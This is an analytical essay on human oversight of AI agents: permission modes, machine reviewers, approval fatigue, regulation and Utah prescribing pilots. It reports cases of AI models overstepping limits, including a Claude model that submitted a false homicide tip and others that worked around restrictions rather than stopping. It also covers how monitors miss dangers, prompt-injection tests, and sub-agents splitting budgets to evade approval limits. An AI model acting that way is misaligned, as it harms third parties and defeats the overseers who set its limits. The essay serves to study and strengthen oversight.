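The 24 decisions are harder than the 360 because a badly chosen limit affects all 20 tasks and the final review covers 40 steps at once. But the owner can make them without rushing, and nothing reaches customers until the review is finished.

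An agent that buys office supplies might compare shops for 30 steps and then take only one step that matters, the payment. A single approval prompt before the payment takes the user almost no time. A €50 spending limit would cap the loss, but the agent could still spend €50 on the wrong paper.

### The settings that the companies offer

When Anthropic launched its newer permission mode in March, Claude Code by default asked before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI controls Codex through a sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy, which determines when it must ask. Users can choose whether a person or a second agent answers the approval requests.

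| Agent and setting | What happens | Where the user stands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual approval | It asks before every file change and command | In the loop |
| Claude Code, auto mode | A second model screens the riskier kinds of action | Over the loop, but in the loop after repeated blocks |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | It doesn't ask | On the loop if the user watches |
| Codex, "untrusted" | It asks before running commands outside a trusted set | In the loop for those commands |
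| Codex, "on-request" | It works freely in a sandbox and asks before going beyond it | Over the loop inside the sandbox, in the loop at its edge |
| Codex, "on-request" with Auto-review | A second agent answers most of those requests | Over the loop |
| Codex, "never" with full access | It doesn't ask and has no sandbox | On the loop if the user watches |

A user who picks the last setting and leaves the agent unattended is technically over the loop, because they wrote the request and can switch the agent off later, but they have set hardly any limits.

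OpenAI is stricter with its own staff. According to *Running Codex safely*, the company requires Codex to stay inside a sandbox. Its network rules allow expected destinations, block some others, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. The same worker can therefore be over the loop for most of the day and in the loop when Codex tries to reach an unfamiliar website.

### When the reviewer is a machine

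Both companies now offer a mode in which a second model handles most approvals. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the screening works:

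1. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits.
2. Almost everything else goes to the reviewing model, including most commands, web access and changes elsewhere on the computer.
3. A fast first pass answers only whether to block the action. If it says yes, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning about it at length.
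4. If the answer is still yes, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user.

The reviewer checks whether the user authorised the specific action, a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one example, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block this because the job might belong to somebody else. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

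Codex's Auto-review uses a separate agent to judge only requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits. OpenAI says it separates the two roles because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat a boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. With Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, according to OpenAI. Some requests still go to the user, such as permission to operate a desktop app.

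These modes keep the approval step but assign it to a machine. The machine reviewer is in the loop, and the user who chose the mode and its rules is over the loop. The user returns to the loop only when the reviewer stops reviewing actions or refers a question to them. A company that described this as having a human in the loop would be right about at most a few actions in every thousand.

The companies are also over the loop, because they decide whether the reviewer should lean towards blocking harmless actions or missing dangerous ones. Anthropic tested its design on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, nearly all of them harmless, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second look reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised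 the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

That may well be a sensible trade, since people who face 850 needless blocks will look for a way to turn the reviewer off, but Anthropic made it on behalf of every user. The 17% is also a rough estimate. With only 52 cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

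This arrangement can satisfy the tracking condition of meaningful human control fairly well, because the reviewer mainly checks actions against what the user wanted. Tracing is more doubtful, because Anthropic's engineers, who know how often the reviewer fails, have never seen the user's files, and the user may never have heard of the 17% failure rate. Publishing the figure helps by giving users the chance to understand what they are relying on.

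A machine reviewer may also miss the same dangers as the agent. Anthropic uses one Claude model to check another, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its reviewer as itself a Codex agent. If both models misinterpret a command in the same way, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistake. A sandbox doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks the action whether or not any model detects the danger.

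### What people do as they gain experience

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions between people and agents, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. A summary on jc-aiwiki gives the main figures for Claude Code:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent approves everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
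| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does before it stops and waits for the user. Newer users are those with fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and about ten in the second. The automatic approval rate passes 40% once users reach around 750 sessions.

People therefore approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience, but interrupt more often. The optimistic explanation is that they move from in the loop to on the loop. Once they let the agent run, they can no longer object when asked to approve each step, so they have to interrupt it instead. We would therefore expect more interruptions from people who still pay attention. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch and so fits this explanation.

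The Greek Courier's repost of the study includes Anthropic's caution that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they never liked. The experienced group may also include more people who wanted an independent agent from the start, since those who didn't may have quit before their 750th session.

The interruption figures don't show whether people stop the right actions. A user may interrupt because the agent is slow or they have thought of a better idea. Most turns are short, but the longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long in case something goes wrong.

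### Are people just clicking "approve"?

The pessimistic explanation is that people stop reading the prompts and then stop wanting them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though its earlier engineering account put the figure at 93%. In a separate study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If a prompt appeared every two minutes, a user would see 600 a week and, at the 97% approval rate, refuse 18.

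As with military targets, a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. OpenAI's reviewing agent, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of what it reviews. Anthropic planted a dangerous command to test how often people would catch it.

A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

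| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer blocked it, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode, on the same commands | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest published support for the fatigue explanation.

But fatigue can't be the only reason testers approved dangerous commands, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of them. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared, since the code wasn't theirs and nothing they owned was at risk. A developer looking after a live payment system might do much better. Reducing the number of prompts would help with fatigue, but it wouldn't by itself fix either of the other problems.

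Such testers would also have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Evidence from code review suggests the same but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points with use while comments on the code fell by 22%, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). This looks like fatigue, but it could also mean that reviewers had learned which changes to trust or that the agents had improved.

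People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole task, against 3% of single actions. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they are good at spotting dangerous ones, since rejecting a plan often just means wanting something different. A user who approves a plan and then lets the agent run is in the loop for the plan and on or over the loop for the steps, rather like a commander who approves a mission but not each shot.

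### What auto mode replaced

Whether machine screening is an improvement depends on what people did before. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had permission rules that let almost any command run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Auto mode adds a check for these people where there was hardly any, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

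Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

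Trajectory Labs, an outside tester hired by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to trick agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without screening, so nearly all of Claude's advantage came from the models themselves rather than their screening. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

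Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results of the planted-command test. It reports that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes, and agents that run for hours are more attractive if nobody has to watch them. This interest doesn't make the test wrong, and the company's staff seem to believe the results. The developer Simon Willison reports hearing from two of them that almost everyone there uses auto mode.

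Nobody seems to have run the same test on people who supervise with an interrupt button, as experienced users are supposedly starting to do. Anthropic compared only people in the loop and a machine in the loop. Testing people who supervise this way would help a lot in deciding between the two explanations.

### The false murder tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites and servers. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in most cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

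The best-documented case happened on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model filled in the form, claiming to recall somebody near the scene who matched the description, though the page didn't describe anyone. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

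The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after it was sent. The website had marked it as spam and never passed it to investigators, so it did no known harm. The police still called the delay "unacceptable", fairly, because a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person for weeks.

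*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases came to light in a review of saved records that began in July. The reviewers started with cybersecurity tests and looked first for severe incidents, then for milder ones. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. The report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so outsiders can't tell how rare the incidents are.

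### Which arrangement would have caught it?

A permission prompt before the agent submitted the form could have worked if somebody had been there to read it, because a made-up murder tip is much easier to recognise as wrong than a line of code. But this was an automated test on random pages. A person who had to approve every click would probably have done no better than the paid testers, so a prompt for form submissions alone would have been much more practical.

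Live supervision would probably have failed to stop the tip, because submitting a form takes an instant and nobody at Anthropic could take the tip back afterwards. But a supervisor who noticed could have phoned the police that afternoon, which would have cut the delay from 81 days to a few hours.

It is harder to say whether a machine reviewer would have blocked the tip. It might have done so because nobody had asked for a tip. But the model had permission to carry out tasks on web pages, and Anthropic's reviewer most often errs when deciding how far a vague permission extends. Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging but unsurprising, since the company already knew about those cases and future ones may differ.

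According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by the end of August the company also had a real-time check in its evaluations that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person. The check looked for models trying to break out of a test environment or getting internet access unexpectedly, and typing a tip into an ordinary web form doesn't fall into either category.

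Later audits did catch the case, and more frequent ones would have caught it sooner, but people can't audit at this scale unaided. For an earlier investigation, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. At one minute per record, that review would take a person about 77 working years. Audits can also leave out relevant records. A previous scan of about 141,000 records had missed a whole set, which turned out to contain a fourth break-in to an outside system.

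The surest protection would have been a limit set in advance. Anthropic could have run the test on saved copies of web pages, or had the surrounding software block forms on all but approved sites. Either limit would have made the test somewhat less realistic but would not have required anyone to watch.

Adding "don't submit forms" to the model's instructions would have been easier but less reliable, because an instruction works only if the model follows it. Fortune describes another case in the same report, in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping first. A block in the surrounding software would have stopped both submissions.

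## What carries over from weapons to commercial agents

Keeping an agent off web forms is the same kind of control as keeping a drone out of a village, so people who build and use agents may learn something from the long debate over human control of weapons. But the two settings differ in at least seven ways. Some of these differences make a loop model work better for agents, and others make it work worse.

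### Seven differences

People can undo much of what a commercial agent does, for example by restoring files it changed, but they cannot undo a missile strike. On-the-loop control therefore works better for agents than for weapons, because stopping an agent a minute late can still prevent most of the harm. Over-the-loop control also works better, because people can correct the mistakes they find in a review. Neither advantage applies to payments to fraudsters, leaked data or sent messages, so approval beforehand is most useful in those cases.

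Agents also tend to have much broader tasks than weapons. Phalanx shoots at fast objects approaching a ship, but a user might ask an agent to organise a house move, which could involve contracts, payments and letters to a landlord. That makes over-the-loop control harder, because whoever sets the limits has to foresee more. Horowitz's imaginary tank had the same problem. A firm can avoid much of this problem by giving its agent a narrow job.

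Soldiers are trained, sometimes poorly, before they operate a weapon, but anyone with a subscription can supervise an agent. This weakens in-the-loop control most, because approving a command means little if the user doesn't understand it. But users know what they want. A shop owner who can't read code can still tell that nobody asked for changes to the refund rules, so a prompt that describes a step's consequences should work better than one that displays a command.

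Commercial agents are mostly easier to test before deployment than weapons are. A company can cheaply run an agent through thousands of past cases, but nobody can stage a realistic war to test a drone. Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments in Utah, tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, its chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Good tests help over-the-loop control by showing which limits an agent needs. But the results go out of date when the company changes the model, and users may connect the agent to tools that nobody tested. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after a weapon changes, but few commercial agents face a comparable rule.

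An army has a single chain of command, so somebody can usually find out who set a drone's limits and order a change. A commercial agent's limits may come from a developer, a firm and a user, none of whom commands the others, which makes over-the-loop control considerably worse.

In most office work, no enemy is trying to jam the user's stop button, so on-the-loop control is easier and limits set in advance stay suitable for longer. But web pages and emails can contain hidden instructions for agents, and users may try to trick an agent, whereas soldiers have little reason to trick their own weapons. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers found potential weaknesses of this kind in an earlier Utah system that renews prescriptions. The state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and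 noted its hard stops against dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation.

Finally, an agent's user often bears the loss when the agent makes a mistake, such as deleting the user's files. This gives the user a reason to read its permission prompts, which helps in-the-loop control, and also some right to skip them. A careless commander mostly endangers other people. Some agents also put other people at risk. For example, an employer's agent can harm a job applicant, who can't interrupt it or see what it asks permission to do. The employer has less reason to check carefully, so there is a stronger case for the law to require careful checks.

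### Do the concepts transfer?

The best argument for applying the loop models to commercial agents is that the models describe who can stop an action, and when, whatever the action is. A veto has to arrive before the effect becomes permanent, whether the effect is an explosion or a bank transfer. Reviewers have limited time in either setting, and automation bias has affected students, pilots and doctors. The idea of supervisory control came from undersea robots, not weapons, so the vocabulary was never exclusively military. Software companies could also use hard lessons that armies have already learned, such as that "get ready" and "fire" should be separate commands. Drafting a payment and sending it should be separate for the same reason.

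The strongest argument that the concepts mislead is that they assume a single action that matters and a person who understands it. A weapon's attack is clearly such an action, but an agent may take hundreds of individually trivial steps, none of which corresponds to pulling the trigger. PDPC made a related point in 2020 about software that recommends shares. Each recommendation may be harmless, but if many investors follow the same software, they may buy and sell together and make the whole market less stable, which a person approving one trade at a time would not see.

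Because the terms come from war, they also suggest a moral seriousness that most agents' actions don't have. According to the dignity argument, a person should consider each killing. There is no similar reason for a person to consider each change to a spreadsheet, and a company that insists on it will use up attention that its staff need for the payment at the end. A company can also call a customer a "human in the loop" to make them sound like a trained officer rather than someone who bought a product to save time.

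The cases for and against applying these models to commercial agents are both persuasive, because the models transfer well to specific actions, such as deleting a database or sending money, but badly to a whole product. It is more useful to ask who can stop a payment and how long they have, which an engineer can answer, than to ask whether an agent has a human in the loop.

### Singapore's matrix and its rules for agents

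Singapore's 2020 framework, published by the PDPC, includes a four-box matrix for choosing between the models. It classifies decisions by whether the severity and probability of harm from a wrong decision are low or high. The framework's example of an online food shop needs nobody in the loop, even if bad suggestions are common, because each does little harm.

That example covers both low-severity boxes, but the framework has no loop model for the other two. The table extends the matrix to agents, with invented examples.

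| Severity of harm | Probability of harm | Example | Control that seems to suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Filing an email in the wrong folder | Occasional review |
| Low | High | Suggesting a product that the user doesn't want | A user who can ignore the suggestion |
| High | High | Choosing drug doses for patients in intensive care | Approval of every dose by a doctor, or no agent |
| High | Low | Deleting a customer database during routine maintenance | A block on deletion, which a person can lift for one particular case |

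The last box is the hardest. The harm is severe enough that approval seems necessary, but people are bad at watching for a danger that appears in, say, only one request in 10,000. It is safer to remove the agent's ability to take the dangerous action and let it do the rest of its work without approval.

PDPC says that besides the severity and probability of harm, organisations may also consider whether people can reverse the harm or obtain redress, and whether human involvement is feasible. It gives high-speed financial trading and driverless vehicles as examples where a human in the loop wouldn't work. For safety-critical systems, it advises organisations to let a person take control, or to ensure the system can shut down safely if human control isn't possible.

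On 22 January 2026 Singapore added guidance for agents, developed by IMDA, its media and communications regulator. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the digital ministry, MDDI, says it builds on the 2020 framework. The new guidance relies less on choosing one position for the human. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* reports that organisations should first pick suitable tasks and restrict an agent's autonomy, tools and access to data, then define "significant checkpoints" at which a person must approve what happens next.

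An agent that handles insurance claims might read documents and draft decisions freely, but have no access to payroll and need a person's approval to reject a claim. In the terms used for weapons, this arrangement puts people over the loop for most of the work and in the loop at the checkpoints where the agent needs approval.

IMDA recognises that a checkpoint can become a formality. According to Fintech News Singapore, it warns that users may trust a system too much because it has been reliable in the past. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that IMDA's framework recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring alongside approvals. IMDA also asks organisations to train their users, which partly addresses the gap between a customer and a soldier.

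This fits agents better than the matrix does, because one agent's actions can fall into all four boxes. But a firm still has to decide which checkpoints are "significant", and it has a commercial reason to want few of them. Firms can interpret that word about as freely as the Pentagon can interpret "appropriate".

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Europe's most detailed legal rule on human oversight of AI doesn't apply to weapons.

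Under Article 14, a company that sells a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

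The amount of oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 doesn't name the loop models. The power to disregard an output suits a person in the loop, and the stop button suits a person on the loop, but an overseer with both could still be ineffective. The Act therefore also requires knowledge, and in that respect it resembles meaningful human control. For example, a recruiter may be able to reorder a software ranking of 400 applicants, but if she doesn't know that the software marks down people with career gaps, she won't know when to override it.

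The warning about automation bias is welcome, but Skitka's experiments suggest that awareness alone doesn't prevent it. A company could comply with the wording by adding a training slide, so regulators should also ask for evidence that overseers catch mistakes.

The article is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their face or another biometric feature. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Separate verification is important because Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, caught no more errors than people working alone.

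The article doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed this. The new date is 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Most coding and shopping agents aren't high-risk, so the article won't apply to them even then.

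### A prescribing pilot that changes models

A loop model can be temporary. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its app can prescribe creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It refers severe cases to a doctor.

Oversight loosens in three stages, according to the company's announcement, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

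1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the app issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app has passed to a clinician.

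The company says the final sample is 10% of each month's prescriptions, while *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a weekly sample. These can both be true if doctors check 10% of prescriptions in weekly batches.

In the first stage the doctors are in the loop under unusually good conditions, because a hundred patients in four weeks is about 25 a week and nobody needs to hurry. The second stage is harder to classify. Doctors are over the loop for the prescription, because nobody watches the app issue it. But they are close to being on the loop for the treatment, because people use acne creams for weeks and a doctor who spots a mistake within seven days can still stop most of the treatment. In the third stage doctors are over the loop for most patients and see the rest only if something goes wrong or the patient contacts them.

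Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said that Utah, in its earlier pilot, had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). He and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The comparison with a licence is useful because nobody approves each prescription that an experienced doctor writes. Instead, society tests doctors thoroughly, limits what they may do and investigates complaints, which is control from over the loop.

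### What a weekly sample can detect

Suppose the app issues 250 prescriptions a week in the third stage, and doctors check 25 at random. If a share *p* of prescriptions is wrong and doctors recognise every error they see, the chance that they catch at least one error in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | Chance of finding an error in one week | Chance in four weeks | Weeks needed for a 95% chance |
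|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 99% | 3 |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% | 120 |

The sample would soon reveal a bad system. At an error rate of 1%, though, finding a single mistake could easily take three months, by which time the app would have issued about 30 wrong prescriptions. The third stage can last at most about 40 weeks, and even in that time the sample would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing a fault that affects one patient in 1,000. If doctors recognised only half the errors, finding one would take roughly twice as long.

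A 10% sample may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause irritation or waste a few weeks, and doctors also review every reported side effect. But those reports depend on somebody noticing a problem. If the app mistook rosacea, another skin condition, for acne, the patient might conclude that the cream didn't work and stop paying. For a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000, a 10% sample would be far too weak a safeguard.

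### When to loosen control and when to tighten it

Nolla's announcement gives three conditions for moving to the next stage: 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. These are sensible, but 100 patients are too few to prove much. If doctors agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

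"Agreement" can also mean different things, as Utah's earlier pilot shows. Since January, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions, and for the first five months a doctor had to approve every renewal. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's decisions to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The figure was 97% when it included renewals that either the first doctor or a second one found appropriate. Doctronic would therefore miss Nolla's 95% threshold on the first measure and meet it on the second. The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

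The doctors' agreement with the app would be better evidence for moving from the first stage to the second if they examined the photographs and chose a treatment before seeing the app's choice. Otherwise, some of the agreement may come from automation bias. The state should also weigh disagreements by their potential harm, as it does for Doctronic, instead of only counting them.

Before the third stage, the state should check the results separately for groups of patients whose cases may differ, such as people with darker skin. If only 50 of the 500 patients belonged to such a group, the true rate of serious errors among them could be almost 6% even with a clean record. Doctronic's pilot similarly requires doctors to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, so a good record with blood-pressure pills doesn't give the system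 more freedom with antidepressants.

A pilot also needs conditions for returning to closer human review. One workable rule would be to review all of a week's prescriptions whenever that week's sample of 25 contains two or more errors. If the true error rate were 1%, chance alone would trigger a full review about once in 39 weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, a full review would usually be triggered within about three weeks. One serious injury should bring back advance approval for similar cases. A substantial change to the AI model should also bring it back until doctors have checked enough new cases.

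Moving back requires enough doctors to do the work. Two doctors who each spend three minutes on each of 250 prescriptions a week need 25 hours between them. If the app became ten times as popular, the reviews would take 250 hours a week, which is work for six or seven full-time doctors. A firm that has let its reviewers go would have to stop taking patients instead, and the state should make sure it does.

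In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The state refused, mainly because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Officials added that they could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The refusal was reasonable at that stage, but the main reason for it will no longer apply once doctors stop approving renewals.

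### Who is over the loop when several parties set the limits

In Utah, the state decides what the app may treat, Nolla decides how it works, doctors check the results, and patients supply the information. Although control is divided, the state's agreement with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. All the parties must sign any change to the approved plan.

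Some important changes may look too small to need signatures. Doctronic's doctors judged that the AI had been "overly cautious" in 31% of the cases it had declined to renew and passed to them. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, responded that it could "tune the system" to approve more. Whoever makes that adjustment is over the loop, because it changes which kind of mistake the system tends to make for every later patient. A regulator that leaves such settings to the company gives up much of its control.

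Most commercial agents have no contract like Utah's. Suppose a developer trains a model, a travel firm connects it to booking and payment tools, and a customer asks for the cheapest flight to San José for under €400. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket to San José, Costa Rica, but the customer wanted San José, California. The purchase is within everyone's limits. The developer didn't know the model would sell flights, the firm assumed customers would specify the country, and the customer assumed the agent would check.

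When parties set different limits on the same thing, the strictest should apply. If the firm allows €1,000 and the customer €400, the agent may spend €400. Behaviour that no party has limited is a harder problem, because each of the three parties is over the loop for only part of what the agent does.

The travel firm is usually best placed to do that job. It chose the tools, it can test them together with the model, and it sees the same mistake across thousands of customers. The developer can't foresee every business that will use the model, and a customer can't inspect it. But responsibility should move to the developer if it hid a known fault, and to the customer if they switched off a clear warning. Mayer Brown describes a similar approach in Singapore's 2026 framework, under which organisations should divide responsibilities clearly among their own teams and, through contracts, with outside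 companies.

Contracts may not settle who pays. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said it is unclear whether the company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, and courts haven't resolved this, mostly because no one has brought them the question (Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026)). A commentator quoted by Drug Topics (2026) expects a Doctronic doctor to remain the listed prescriber even when the AI decides alone. The company and its doctors have reportedly accepted liability, but a doctor whose name is on thousands of prescriptions they never saw could easily become a moral crumple zone.

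Human control is harder when agents direct other agents. Suppose a manager gives a lead agent €2,000 to book travel for five employees and requires approval for any purchase over €500. The lead agent starts five other agents and gives each a booking to make. If each buys a ticket for €450, they spend €2,250 without anyone being asked for approval. If the lead agent passes the full budget to each, they could spend €10,000 without any single agent exceeding the limit it received.

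The remedy is to limit the whole task rather than each agent. The surrounding software should keep one shared budget, and an agent should never be able to give another agent more power than it has. Approval rules should count related purchases together. Limits stated only in instructions are especially unreliable here because a lead agent may leave one out when it instructs the others.

People also need to be able to trace the chain of delegation afterwards. Under Singapore's framework, each agent should have its own identity, tied to the agent or user that supervises it. That helps only if the chain ends with a person who could have changed the agents' limits. If ten agents each start ten more, the manager is nominally over the loop for 110 agents, most of which they did not choose to start and may not know exist.
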